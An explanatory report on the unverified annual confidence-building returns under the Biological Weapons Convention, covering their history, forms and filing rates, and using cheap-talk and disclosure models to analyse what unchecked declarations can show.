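# Unverified declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention, and what they imply for declarations about AI safety practice

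## The Convention and its annual returns

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is an international treaty that bans weapons made from bacteria, viruses and other living agents, or from the poisons that organisms produce. It opened for signature in 1972, came into force in 1975, and was the first treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons. It now has 189 parties. In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year through confidence-building measures (CBMs). Each state should report on its high-security laboratories, its defensive research, unusual outbreaks of disease on its territory and any past weapons programme. A state's report for one year is called a return, and nobody checks it. Companies that build AI systems, and some governments, now make comparable statements about how they train and test those systems for safety, so the Convention's long experience of self-reporting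 is useful outside biology.

### What the treaty bans, and how a party can complain

*Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), a background paper from the BWC Implementation Support Unit, the small UN-based office that serves the treaty, lists the main duties. Article I bans parties from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring or keeping biological weapons. Article II requires them to destroy any they hold or turn them to peaceful purposes. Article III bans them from passing such weapons to anyone or helping others make them, and Article IV requires them to prevent anyone under their jurisdiction from making them.

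Article I restricts biological agents according to their purpose and contains no list of forbidden microbes. A party may keep and grow a dangerous pathogen so long as the type and quantity make sense for medical, protective or other peaceful work. The drafters had little choice, since people who develop vaccines need the same organisms that a weapons programme would want. But compliance is hard to check, because a vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can have similar equipment, safety precautions and staff qualifications. Such work is usually called dual-use. Much of the difference lies in what the work is for, which a visitor can't tell from the equipment. The Implementation Support Unit (ISU) describes biological weapons as relatively easy to develop, transfer and conceal compared with other weapons of mass destruction, and the Soviet Union hid a large part of its programme inside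 Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation.

The BWC has no inspectors and, unlike the treaty that bans chemical weapons, no international organisation to implement it. Negotiations on a protocol that would have added inspections collapsed in 2001. A party that suspects another of violating the Convention has two options, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a web page of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. It can consult the other state under Article V, alone or together with other parties, or ask the UN Security Council to investigate under Article VI. All parties have promised to cooperate with any such investigation. However, the Council's five permanent members are all parties to the Convention and can each veto an investigation, so the second option is weakest against the states with the most capacity to cheat.

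### How the returns came about

The returns were an attempt to address this gap without reopening the treaty. Every five years or so the parties hold a Review Conference, where they can change how the Convention works. At the second, in September 1986, they agreed to exchange information to "prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions" and to improve cooperation in peaceful biology. This aim is modest, since it concerns misunderstanding between states that have nothing to hide at least as much as it concerns cheating.

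According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022), the 1986 conference settled on four topics (laboratories, outbreaks, publications and contacts between scientists) and left the details to experts. Specialists from 39 parties met from 31 March to 15 April 1987. They decided which laboratories to count and what made an outbreak abnormal, drew up forms for three of the four topics, and set the timetable. They did not settle who would pay. The UN Secretariat had said the work would add no cost to its regular budget, and the parties never explicitly agreed to pay for it.

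Most of what a return contains today dates from the Third Review Conference in 1991, when the parties revised the existing forms and added a cover sheet and sections on biodefence, national legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories. The 2006 conference left the forms unchanged but changed how the returns were circulated. Until then, UN staff had compiled the untranslated returns into a document that typically ran to more than 1,000 pages in a mixture of six languages, and had posted printed copies to diplomatic missions. The staff also had no explicit authority even to send a reminder.

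In 2011 the parties made small revisions to the forms. They dropped Form D, on contacts between scientists, cut parts of the outbreak form and amended two others. Ten working papers with proposals for further changes followed between 2018 and 2020, but the parties reached no consensus on any outcome. As of August 2025 the forms had not changed since the 2011 conference.

### The present forms

UNODA's *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* (2012) contains the current cover sheet and six forms, lettered A to G with no D.

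The cover sheet, or Form 0, is a grid with one row for each part of the return. Beside each row a state can tick "Nothing to declare", or tick "Nothing new to declare" and give the year in which it last had something to report. A state that does little biology can complete much of its return this way. But ticking "Nothing to declare" in the row for past programmes amounts to a statement about everything the state has done in this field since 1946.

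Form A is the longest. In the first part, a state lists every laboratory with maximum containment (biosafety level 4, or BSL-4), which is used for the most dangerous pathogens. For each one, it gives the name, address, responsible organisation, source of funding (including whether the defence ministry pays), number and size of the containment units, and a general description of the work, including the types of organism. A state without such a laboratory need only say whether it has laboratories at level 3 or level 2. Several of the 53 diplomats and independent experts interviewed for *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that much high-consequence research does not need BSL-4 and so may never appear in the returns.

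The second part of Form A deals with biodefence, meaning research on protection against biological attack. A state first says whether it has a programme. If it does, it describes the programme's aims, its funding, the share that goes to contractors, and the chain of command, with a diagram. It also completes a separate sheet for each facility that devotes "a substantial proportion of its resources" to the programme. The sheet covers floor space at each safety level, military and civilian staff, scientific disciplines, funding, publications over the past twelve months, and the work itself, including any outdoor studies. UNODA's text sets no figure for "substantial", so each state decides which of its facilities qualify.

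These questions suit a time when programmes were large and needed large buildings. Some of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed argued that floor space and headcounts are now poorer guides to which programmes a state could convert to offensive use, because modern biotechnology lets researchers do at small scale what once took a large plant.

On Form B, a state reports outbreaks of disease that seem to depart from the normal pattern. It gives the time and place of the outbreak, the suspected source, symptoms, cases, deaths, and the authorities' response. The instructions describe outbreaks near a declared laboratory as particularly important to report. In 2011 the parties added a line acknowledging that no universal standard exists for what counts as a departure from normal. A state may satisfy the form by linking to a website that carries outbreak reports.

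Form C concerns openness in science. States describe their policy on publishing research related to the Convention and name the journals where that research appears. The accompanying text recommends that basic research generally be unclassified, and that applied research be unclassified as far as national and commercial interests allow.

For Form E, a state fills in a table of yes-or-no boxes. The rows cover the ban on weapons, exports of microbes and toxins, imports, and laboratory safety and security. The columns record whether the state has legislation, regulations or other measures in each area, and whether it has amended them in the past year. The form does not cover whether anyone enforces them. States should be ready to supply the texts on request.

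Form F, which covers offensive and defensive work since 1 January 1946, is the only place where a state has to say outright whether it ever had a biological weapons programme. A state that answers yes gives the dates and summarises the work, from research through production and stockpiling to the destruction of what it had made. An early answer can stay on file for a long time. Rappert and Gould (2014), in *Biological Weapons Convention*, built their study around South Africa, which had not revised its declaration of the apartheid-era government's chemical and biological warfare programme.

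The last form, G, lists factories that make human vaccines. The exchange includes them because a plant equipped to grow microbes in bulk for a vaccine could in principle grow them for a weapon. Form G does not cover animal vaccine plants, but Russia has proposed adding them.

### A finished return, and where it goes

The United States is a convenient example because it has published its returns online since 2010. The US Department of State's *Confidence-Building Measure Return Covering 2014* (2015) is dated 15 April 2015, the filing deadline. A country with that much biological work can't complete its return just by ticking boxes on the cover sheet. For 2014 the department had to list each American maximum-containment laboratory separately, with its size and funders. It also had to describe the national biodefence programme and its budget, and fill in a sheet for every major facility with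 details such as the number of technicians and the year's published papers. It then had to complete a table of laws and declare the country's vaccine plants. On Form F it had either to describe the offensive programme that President Nixon ended in 1969 or to name the year of an earlier return that did. A small state with no high-containment laboratory and no biodefence programme can answer the same forms in a few pages.

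A return covers the previous calendar year and is due by 15 April each year, although UNODA's *How to submit* tells officials that a late return is much better than none. States may also submit partial returns. In 2012 and 2013 the parties endorsed a step-by-step approach, in which a state starts with the forms it can manage and adds the rest later, with no negative consequences if its first attempt is "less than perfect".

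Each state also chooses whether to make its return public or restrict it to other parties, who need a password to read it. Anyone can read the public returns, which are listed by country on UNODA's web page *CBM Report Submissions*. Returns are restricted by default, as UNODA's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) explains, and most states leave them that way. Under a rule from 2006, nobody may circulate a return further without the express permission of the state that filed it. Shearer and colleagues note that Belgium and the United States each filed both a public and a restricted version in 2023, so the public American return may not include everything the United States told the other parties.

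### What "politically binding" means

The Convention's text does not mention the returns, and the parties still disagree about whether they have to file them. Shearer and colleagues trace the phrase "politically binding measures" to the 1986 conference. In interviews from May 2023 to January 2024, almost forty years later, they found substantial support for two incompatible readings of the phrase among both national delegations and independent experts. They chose their interviewees for expertise and 11 states declined to take part, so the study can't show how the membership as a whole divides.

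Those who consider the annual returns a duty argue that a political commitment is still binding. The parties adopted the measures by consensus in the final declarations of two Review Conferences, and they treat as settled other decisions made the same way, such as the collection of annual dues and the calendar of meetings. Those who consider the returns optional reply that only a legal mandate can oblige a state, and that the returns have none.

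UN officials have not been consistent either. In its guide, UNODA quotes the 1986 decision that parties "are to implement" the measures and concludes that every party is required to take part, though the guide has no formal status. On its web page *Confidence Building Measures*, UNODA says only that parties "should" submit returns. Review Conferences since 1986 have urged or called upon states to file.

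The case for a duty looks stronger on the 1986 wording, since "are to implement" is an odd way to phrase an invitation, though the next words, "on the basis of mutual co-operation", give the other reading some support. The answer makes little practical difference. Even in 2024, when a record 113 states filed, dozens did not, and the exchange has no penalty for a missing or false return.

### What the ISU may and may not do

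The returns go to the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), which the 2006 Review Conference created. It is part of the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The parties pay for it, and in 2022 they agreed to increase its staff from three to four. Its tasks are clerical and educational. It sends a reminder three months before the deadline, receives and posts the returns, runs the website, answers questions, arranges training for states that ask for it, and reports each year on how many parties took part.

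The Implementation Support Unit (ISU) says it has no mandate to carry out "any analysis of the content" of the returns. Its statistics are limited because it takes them from the ticks on the cover sheet, and states fill in the "nothing new" box in different ways. There is no budget for translation, although the electronic platform that opened in March 2024 offers machine translation. If a return contradicts last year's, or leaves out a laboratory that appears in the scientific literature, the ISU has no authority to raise the matter. Another state party could raise it under Article V, but only if someone there had read the return closely enough to notice.

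Daniel Feakes, the unit's chief, told the parties in a briefing on 14 August 2025 that CBMs are "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification" and were not designed as tools for assessing compliance (transcript in United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group*, 2025). He was using "declaration" in its arms-control sense, for a statement that a treaty obliges a state to make and that inspectors can then test. But forms E, F and G all have "Declaration" in their titles, where the word has a looser sense. In everyday English, too, a government that signs a statement about its own conduct has made a declaration.

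At the same meeting, delegates discussed a proposal to let the ISU compile factual information from the returns. Switzerland supported it and wanted the unit's reports, which currently only count submissions, to include qualitative information as well. The Swiss delegate also suggested that some of the forms might one day become binding declarations in a verification system. Iran asked what sources the ISU would use and said they should not include open sources. Under Iran's condition, the unit could compare returns with each other but not with journal articles or news reports.

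## What an unchecked declaration can show

Feakes's remark separates things that diplomats and commentators often confuse. Suppose a state has one large defence laboratory. If it publishes the laboratory's address, budget and list of papers, it is sharing information that other governments may find useful, but it has claimed nothing about whether it complies with the treaty. If it states that the laboratory does no offensive work, it is making a declaration, a claim about its own conduct that could be false. If it states that a committee reviewed every project before work began, it is making a procedural declaration, which attests that its staff followed a procedure. Verification falls to an outsider, who compares the state's claims with evidence the state does not control and judges whether the state complies.

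Readers can easily infer too much from procedural declarations. The committee may have met every month and approved every project, and one project may still be for a weapon, because the members saw only a cover title or belong to the weapons programme themselves. Similarly, a state can truthfully report on Form E that it has a law against biological weapons while its army makes them, and an AI company can truthfully state that it ran certain safety tests even if those tests could miss the danger. But procedures leave records, so an inspector who can't tell a laboratory's purpose from its equipment can at least ask to see the committee's minutes.

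In a single return, the list of vaccine plants in Form G is close to plain information, while Form F is a declaration in the everyday sense. No part of the exchange is verification. Delegates describe the exchange in very different terms. According to the United Nations transcript of the meeting where Feakes spoke, the delegates of Japan and Algeria both spoke in favour of filing. Japan's delegate said that the measures "provide transparent evidence of each party's compliance", while Algeria's said that voluntary measures which nobody can verify lack the authority to deal with serious doubts about compliance.

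Richard Guthrie writes in CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a briefing for the same session, that some analysts see openness and verification as separate activities but many others see them as points on one continuum. He says the main difference is legal form, with confidence-building usually resting on less formal arrangements and verification on binding ones. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, similarly sorts the existing tools into legally binding, politically binding and wholly voluntary layers. It treats verification as a fourth layer that the parties have so far been unable to establish.

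Panama's delegate wanted to build on the overlap, and suggested that returns could serve as declarations, or as pointers for on-site inspections, in a future verification system. Guthrie's account of the debate, CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025), also records the contrary position that the returns cover some of the information a verification system would need but could not be the model for its declarations.

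Part of this disagreement comes from treating legal form and strength of evidence as one question. A treaty could oblige every state to declare its laboratories without giving anyone the power to check. Those binding declarations would reveal no more about a careful cheat than the present returns do. The voluntary laboratory visits that Germany's delegate proposed would create no new legal duty, but they could show outsiders something the host had not fully arranged. The continuum view seems right about evidence, because outsiders can learn more in small steps. But adding detail to the forms would not give anyone a mandate to judge compliance by them.

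### Cheap talk

How much an unchecked return shows depends on what a cheat would have filed. Economists study this problem as "cheap talk", meaning statements that carry no direct penalty for the speaker, whether true or false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. A sender who knows something the receiver does not chooses a message. The receiver reads it and takes an action that affects them both.

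Suppose that other governments treat a state better after a clean return than after a worrying one. Complying and cheating states both want the better treatment, and neither loses anything by filing a clean return, so both file one. Governments that understand this learn nothing from a clean return and should treat the state as they would have without it. Sobel's survey *Signaling Games* (2007) makes the same point about job applicants. If applicants could simply announce their ability, they would all announce whatever earned the highest wage, and employers would pay everyone the same.

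The argument holds even if most states are honest. In the example, the complying states all tell the truth, but their returns are no evidence of compliance because a cheating state would have filed the same thing.

Talk can inform when the two sides want similar things. According to *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, there is an outcome in which the sender reveals everything if sender and receiver have the same interests. If their interests are directly opposed, messages convey no information. Sobel and Crawford found that between these extremes, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and communication is more informative when the two sides' preferences are closer.

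An invented example shows why the ranges appear. A country's biodefence budget is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 100 million dollars. The country complies with the treaty but would like others to think its budget is 10 million lower than it is. If readers believed exact figures, the country would understate them. Readers would learn to correct for this and the country would understate further, until exact figures meant nothing. The country could still credibly choose between two words, "small" for budgets up to 70 million and "large" for the rest. Readers would guess the average of each range, which is 35 million for "small" and 85 million for "large". A country that spends exactly 70 million would like readers to think 60 million, and both guesses miss that by 25 million. Countries that spend less therefore prefer "small" and countries that spend more prefer "large", so none gains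 by lying. In this example, no finer set of words would be credible, and if the country wanted to look smaller by 25 million or more, even two words would not be. Readers may therefore learn only a rough figure from a form with space for an exact one, even when the state complies with the treaty.

An unchecked declaration can serve the modest aim of 1986, which was to reduce suspicion between governments. Two governments with nothing to hide both want to avoid a scare over a new vaccine plant, and declaring the plant can prevent one. This works if the government reading the declaration already thinks the other is honest. The declaration isn't a reason to think so, because a government with something to hide would have made the same one.

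Communication can also fail when the sender and receiver have identical interests. Sobel notes that there is always a possible outcome in which the receiver ignores the messages, so the sender has no reason to put anything useful in them. The annual exchange could fail this way, since few officials regularly read other countries' returns.

### When silence is telling

A cheat in these examples can lie freely, whereas the sellers in Grossman (1981), *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, can keep quiet but can't lie, because anyone can check their claims after the sale at no cost. In his example, a seller has a box that holds up to 100 apples. If the label promises at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have made more money by promising seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes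 that the box is empty. The seller foresees this and so discloses the true number, although no law requires it.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who may omit facts but not misreport them. If the buyer can detect that the salesman has withheld something, the buyer's best policy is "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything. Economists call this unravelling. The seller with the best goods discloses, which makes silence look worse, so the next best discloses too, until only the worst has any reason to stay quiet.

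This works only if somebody can check the claim. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who says "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", which is too vague to test. He adds that where guarantees are free, buyers should treat a claim without one as though the seller had said nothing. It would be unfair to apply that rule to the returns, because a state that wanted to guarantee its return would have no inspectors to invite. Opening a laboratory to foreign visitors is perhaps the nearest substitute.

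But even a state that gives visitors generous access can prove only certain things. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can show that she plays well by playing, but can't show that she plays no better than that, since she might be holding back. Similarly, a state can prove that it has a laboratory by letting people in, but it has no comparable way to prove that it doesn't have another one somewhere else. The same problem applies to the claim that matters most under the Convention, that a state has no weapons programme.

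Silence can also be innocent. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) reviews the research and identifies two reasons why unravelling is incomplete. Disclosure may be costly, so some senders with middling news stay silent, or the receiver may be unsure whether the sender knows anything. In an example from *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a seller's quality test is occasionally inconclusive, so a seller whose goods failed can keep quiet and pass for one who got no result.

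Both reasons apply to the returns. Bhutan's delegate told the August 2025 meeting that small states' main problem is a lack of technical capacity, not of political will. Feakes reported that in many countries the official who prepares the return has no legal power to demand information from other parts of government. Such an official might leave the biodefence section blank because the defence ministry never replied. The step-by-step approach, under which states may start with a partial return, probably brings in more returns, but it also gives a state with something to hide a respectable reason for leaving a form out.

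A blank means more when the state plainly has the information and could easily supply it. If a government has described its biodefence programme every year for a decade and then drops the section without explanation, other governments have good reason to ask why, but they may not. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which some players could disclose private information to other players or withhold it. Senders tended to disclose good news and withhold bad news, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Governments seldom get such feedback, because they rarely find out what another state left out.

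### A worked example

A likelihood ratio puts a number on what a piece of evidence is worth. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a state cheats, divided by the probability of seeing it if the state complies. To update a belief, a reader multiplies the odds of cheating by this ratio:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of one leaves the odds unchanged. Milgrom calls such evidence neutral because it changes nobody's beliefs, whatever they were beforehand.

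The following numbers are invented for illustration. Of 100 states, 5 cheat, and all 100 file returns with nothing suspicious on the surface. If nobody examines the returns, the chance that any given filer cheats is 5%, the same as before anyone filed. Suppose instead that readers study every return closely, find an inconsistency in 30% of the cheats' returns, and wrongly flag 5% of the honest ones. On average they flag 1.5 cheats and 4.75 honest states, so a flagged state has a 24% chance of being a cheat. Of the 93.75 states they pass, 3.5 cheat, or 3.7%. If they have time to read only one return in ten, chosen at random, most of the cheats' returns go unread, and the absence of a flag is very weak evidence of honesty.

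| What is known about a state's return | Probability if the state cheats | Probability if it complies | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the state cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The state filed it, and nobody examined it | 100% | 100% | 1 | 5% |
| Readers examined it and found nothing | 70% | 95% | 0.74 | 3.7% |
| Readers examined it and flagged it | 30% | 5% | 6 | 24% |
| Readers raised no flag, but read only one return in ten | 97% | 99.5% | 0.97 | 4.9% |

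A flag changes the estimate much more than a clean result does, but about three-quarters of the flagged states are honest. A flag therefore justifies a question under Article V but is far from enough to justify an accusation.

If readers wrongly flagged 1% of honest states instead of 5%, the chance that a flagged state is cheating would rise to 61%, but the chance that a state that passed is cheating would barely change, at 3.6%. A clean result is reassuring only if readers catch most cheats. If they caught 90% of them and still wrongly flagged 5% of honest states, a state that passed would have only about a 0.6% chance of being a cheat.

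The number of returns filed enters these calculations only as a total. If every state already files, or if cheating and honest states are equally likely to file, a record number of submissions is not evidence of which states comply.

### What can give a statement weight

An unchecked statement is better evidence of honesty when it is harder, riskier or more expensive for a cheat to make than for an honest state. Outside information is the most direct way to create that difference. Suppose a state declares three laboratories, and a foreign researcher finds a fourth in the address lines of journal articles. If such a mismatch turns up for 40% of cheats, and for 10% of honest states because their officials forgot a site, the likelihood ratio is 4 and the chance of cheating rises from 5% to about 17%. If the mismatch is as common among honest states as among cheats, finding it does not change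 the chance of cheating.

Honest error therefore matters a great deal, and it is probably common. States fill in even the cover sheet differently, and Shearer and colleagues list doubts about the completeness and accuracy of returns among the reasons for their limited value. Clearer forms would reduce innocent mismatches and make the remaining mismatches more informative.

More material for such comparisons is becoming available. NTI (2025), an American non-profit group that works on nuclear and biological threats, has compiled options for collecting and analysing data on biological research, along with procedures and institutions to support the work. UNIDIR (2023), in a primer on verifying the Convention, tabulates actions that could indicate compliance or non-compliance. Analysts can use such lists to decide where to look, but they still have to estimate how often an honest state would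 show the same signs. They also need sources that the suspected state doesn't control. If a government decides what its scientists publish, the absence of suspicious papers is poor evidence of compliance.

Detail can also expose a false declaration, because it has to stay consistent from year to year. Suppose a state disguises a weapons laboratory as a defensive one and reports 200 scientists, a steady budget and 60 published papers. The next year the scientists have moved to secret work and the papers fall to four. The state must now explain the drop, list invented papers that anyone can try to look up, or report fewer scientists and explain where they went. An honest state can copy its figures from its files. The detail is evidence of honesty only because lying takes more effort. In the standard theory of costly signals, as Sobel explains it, a university degree is evidence of ability because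 able people find it easier to get. Even a very long declaration is no evidence of honesty if a cheat with enough clerks can produce one just as easily.

A long run of clean returns may be little better evidence than a single one. In the worked example, ten clean years in a row would lower the chance of cheating to about 0.25% if readers had an independent 30% chance of catching a cheat each year. But the 30% might instead be the share of cheats who are careless, while the other 70% have a good cover story that passes every year. If the honest states that pass are also the same ones each time, the chance stays at 3.7% however long the record grows. The true figure is presumably between these two. The cover sheet makes the higher one more likely, because a state can tick "Nothing new to declare" and leave an old story untouched, with no new details to get wrong.

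A penalty for lying can make a statement more credible. Sobel points out that patients can trust a framed medical degree partly because a doctor faces heavy penalties for faking one. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, places lying with no deterrent at one end of a scale and the impossibility of lying at the other. Most real cases fall between them, because a liar may face random audits and fines, need effort to falsify records, or simply dislike lying. When the deterrent is moderate, nearly everyone in his model exaggerates, readers discount the claims accordingly, and a sender who told the plain truth would look worse than he is. A stronger deterrent reduces the exaggeration, but readers can never tell all senders apart, because some whose situations differ still make the same, most favorable claim. A return with nothing to declare is already the most favorable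 claim, so on this model some states with something to hide would still submit the same return as states with nothing to hide.

Suppose that exposure of a false return would be so damaging that four of the five cheats choose not to file, while ten of the 95 honest states fail to file because they are short of staff. The chance that a state is cheating is then only 1.2% if it files and 29% if it doesn't, so the penalty has made not filing evidence of cheating. If 40 honest states fail to file, though, the figure for non-filers drops to 9%, because more of them are honest. Helping small states complete their forms would therefore make not filing stronger evidence of cheating, even though nobody suspects the states being helped.

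To deter lying, the penalty must also add to what the cheat already faces. A state caught with a secret weapons programme would be in serious trouble whatever its return said, so the extra punishment for a false Form F may hardly matter to it. That punishment would matter more to a state that had only understated the size of a lawful laboratory. Penalties for false returns may therefore discourage small lies more than large ones, and they deter a lie only if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of exposure, outweighs what the lie gains.

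People inside a programme can supply information that an outside reader lacks. Sobel describes models in which a receiver compares reports from two informed senders. Both senders can report honestly if neither would gain from the receiver's reaction to a disagreement, and this condition is easier to meet when their biases are small. A government and its scientists can be two such senders if the scientists know the truth and have some way to tell it.

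Suppose 200 people know what a secret laboratory is for, and each has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them talks is then 87%. If the initial chance that the state is cheating is 5%, and nobody in an honest state makes a false accusation, a year without a leak lowers that chance to 0.7%. If only ten of the laboratory's 200 employees know its purpose, the chance of a leak falls to about 10%, and a year without one lowers the chance of cheating only to 4.5%. Fear of punishment would make a leak less likely still, as would loyalty among people whose careers depend on the programme. The official who signs the return may also sincerely believe a false declaration if the defence ministry has told them nothing about the programme.

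## Who files returns, what they contain and who reads them

More governments file returns now than at any time since the exchange began in 1987. In 2021, more than half of the parties took part for the first time, according to Shearer and colleagues. CBW Events describes a small peak in 2016, when a Review Conference drew attention to the subject, a dip in 2017 and a rise ever since. The total passed 100 in 2023 and reached 113 in 2024, about 60% of the 187 states that then belonged to the Convention. By 12 September 2025, 108 of the 189 parties had filed for that year, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, which expected the final total to set another record.

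Published counts differ a little:

| Year of filing | Returns | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 104 | Shearer and colleagues, leaving out duplicates |
| 2023 | 106 | CBW Events |
| 2024 | 113 | United Nations transcript (Feakes) and CBW Events |
| 2025, to 11 August | 101 | CBW Events, from the UN website |
| 2025, to mid-August | 102 | United Nations transcript (Feakes) |
| 2025, to 12 September | 108 | BWC Implementation Support Unit |

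The figures for 2025 differ only because returns were still coming in. It is less clear why the 2023 figures differ by two. Late filing is the likelier explanation, since CBW Events published its figure a year or so after Shearer and colleagues published theirs. Shearer and colleagues also left out extra copies from Belgium, Canada, Tajikistan and the United States, but that would account for a gap of four. Sources also disagree about which year the record of 113 returns belongs to. The ISU's paper describes them as covering activities in 2024, whereas Feakes said the unit received them in 2024, so they would cover 2023. The paper's wording is probably a slip, because it gives 108 as the running total for the next round.

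Many states file late. In 2025, 67 met the April deadline, up from 39 in 2020. Feakes said that he had 102 returns by mid-August, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier, so about 25 of the 113 returns in 2024 must have arrived more than four months after they were due.

### Regular filers, occasional filers and states that never file

A yearly total doesn't show whether the same states file each time. Feakes said in his August 2025 briefing that 63 states had filed in each of the past six years, according to the United Nations transcript, which is automatic and not an official record. Another 35 had never filed, down from 62 in 2020. That leaves 91 parties that have filed at some point but missed at least one of those six years. The regular group may have grown since, because some states had yet to file for 2025 when he spoke.

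A state can count as a "regular" filer by either of two standards and still leave gaps of a year or two. In its paper on the Middle East, the BWC Implementation Support Unit calls a state regular if it filed in at least three of the past five years, and 13 of the region's 19 parties qualify. Shearer and colleagues instead count states that filed in more than half of the years since 2000 or at least seven times since 2013.

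Even if all 189 parties filed returns, some countries would be missing. Egypt and Syria have signed the Convention but not ratified it, and Israel has done neither. In the Middle East, 17 of the 19 parties have filed at least once. Sudan and Comoros have not, though Comoros joined only in February 2025.

States that file once tend to keep filing. Of the 128 that had sent a first return by 2020, Shearer and colleagues found that 88 filed in at least half of the years that followed. Excluding the early adopters that have filed consistently since the first five years, the figure is 54 out of 90. Nine states filed for the first time in the first eight months of 2025, compared with one in all of 2020. It would be risky to expect recent newcomers to be as consistent, because many had help that may not last.

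### Why states don't file

Feakes told the parties that states which file irregularly or have never filed had given the ISU little information about their reasons. He reported that governments in contact with the unit, many of which had asked for help, mentioned officials who don't know the forms, too few staff, no structure for coordinating ministries, too little time before the deadline, and no legal power to demand the data.

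A poll taken at a workshop in Geneva in late 2024 supports part of this account. The ISU held the workshop for national contact points, the officials governments name to handle Convention business, and about 60 of the roughly 90 participants answered. About 42% of respondents had worked on returns for only one or two years. A third spent more than two weeks preparing their country's return, and another fifth spent about two weeks. Almost half wanted help, with 39% saying they had a basic knowledge but needed guidance and 10% saying they would need significant assistance. Officials from states that sent nobody to the workshop are presumably no better prepared.

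The other main source is the Johns Hopkins study by Shearer and colleagues. The team invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, and held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries, 38 of whom worked on or with national delegations and 15 of whom were independent experts. The interviewers had a list of topics but let people dwell on what mattered to them. The team then sorted the responses under 73 headings. It concentrated on subjects that came up in at least ten interviews, subjects that delegations and independent experts raised at markedly different rates, and some that it had judged important from the start.

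This design is much better suited to surveying opinion among people who know the system than to finding out why some states don't file. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with states that filed regularly, three with states that had recently started, and only two with states that had filed rarely or never. Nobody on the published list of interviewees comes from Russia, China or Iran, although three delegation members asked to be left off. The list includes Feakes and his deputy, so where the study agrees with the ISU's briefing, the two are not entirely independent. The team said it was reporting interviewees' views without judging whether they were right.

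The interviewees mostly described filing returns as a lot of work for little benefit. A first return takes far more work than later ones, because someone has to find out which laboratories and ministries hold the information. In small delegations, the same few people also write reports on other agreements, including one to the UN Security Council on keeping weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and another to the World Health Organization on health security. They also doubt that anyone will use the return. Low participation makes the exchange less useful, which gives other governments less reason to join. Some governments also consider the exchange voluntary.

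Some evidence suggests that practical help leads more states to file. Since 2022 the ISU has run 55 training activities for 1,888 people from 145 parties, and over roughly the same period the number of states that had never filed fell by almost half. Feakes credited the increase in returns largely to this outreach, along with greater interest from governments. Nobody ran a controlled comparison, and governments that ask for training may already have decided to file. Still, if most of the states that had never filed were trying to hide weapons work, training would probably not have led so many of them to start.

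Donors paid for much of this, and Feakes warned that the progress could reverse if their voluntary contributions stopped. The rising total therefore partly reflects how much some governments have spent on teaching others to file. It is not a sign that more states are complying with the treaty.

### What a missing return shows

No government has said that it doesn't file because it has something to hide, and none would. But a state can also file and leave things out, and a bland return probably won't draw attention the way a missing one can. The interviewees who worried about deliberate omissions were thinking of certain states that do file. Russia's delegate told the August 2025 meeting that his country had taken part every year since 1987, which includes the last years of the Soviet Union.

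In 2024, 74 of the 187 parties didn't file, which limits how much suspicion a missing return can justify. Suppose, for illustration, that five parties had secret weapons programmes. Even if none of the five filed, the chance that a given non-filer was cheating would be 5 in 74, or about 7%, compared with 2.7% for all parties. If all five filed, a missing return would show that a state had no such programme.

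If one of the 63 states that file every year misses a year, the gap deserves more attention, because that state evidently knows how to file. But another government might do well to start with a friendly phone call, since so many contact points are new to the work that a single retirement could explain a missed year. A missing return means almost nothing in May or June, because many returns arrive in the autumn.

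### What the returns are worth when they come

The yearly total also includes returns that vary widely in completeness. There is no minimum for a return, so a state that submits one form counts the same as the United States, which submits a full set. Some of the growth since 2020 may consist of partial returns from newcomers. That would be a reasonable way to start, but it means that not all of the 113 returns are complete accounts of national activity.

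Shearer and colleagues divide quality into completeness, accuracy and detail, and a return can easily do well on one and badly on another. For example, the table of laws on Form E may be complete and accurate but lack detail. Some interviewees would prefer a description of how the laws work in practice. Others wanted descriptions of research programmes instead of lists of the resulting papers, most of which anyone can find in a public database.

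Many interviewees worried that information in the returns was wrong or missing. Some thought that states report only what they want to, and are unlikely to include anything incriminating or anything that others couldn't find elsewhere. If they are right, a return mainly saves a well-informed reader the days it would take to collect the same information. It would be more useful to a small government with no analysts of its own, if someone there reads it.

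Many of the faults are probably innocent. States differ over what counts as biodefence, and key terms change meaning in translation. For example, two countries' armies might run similar vaccine laboratories. One country describes its laboratory as a biodefence facility, while the other regards its own as part of the health service and ticks "Nothing to declare". Neither is lying, but a reader who compares the two returns will think that only one country has a programme. Officials also make mistakes, and in many countries nobody has time to check the return before filing it.

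Repeated entries are also hard to interpret. Several delegations told the Johns Hopkins team that they start from last year's return and update it where necessary. This is a sensible way to save time, but it also carries old mistakes forward. If a laboratory's entry is the same two years running, nothing may have changed there, or nobody may have asked the laboratory for an update.

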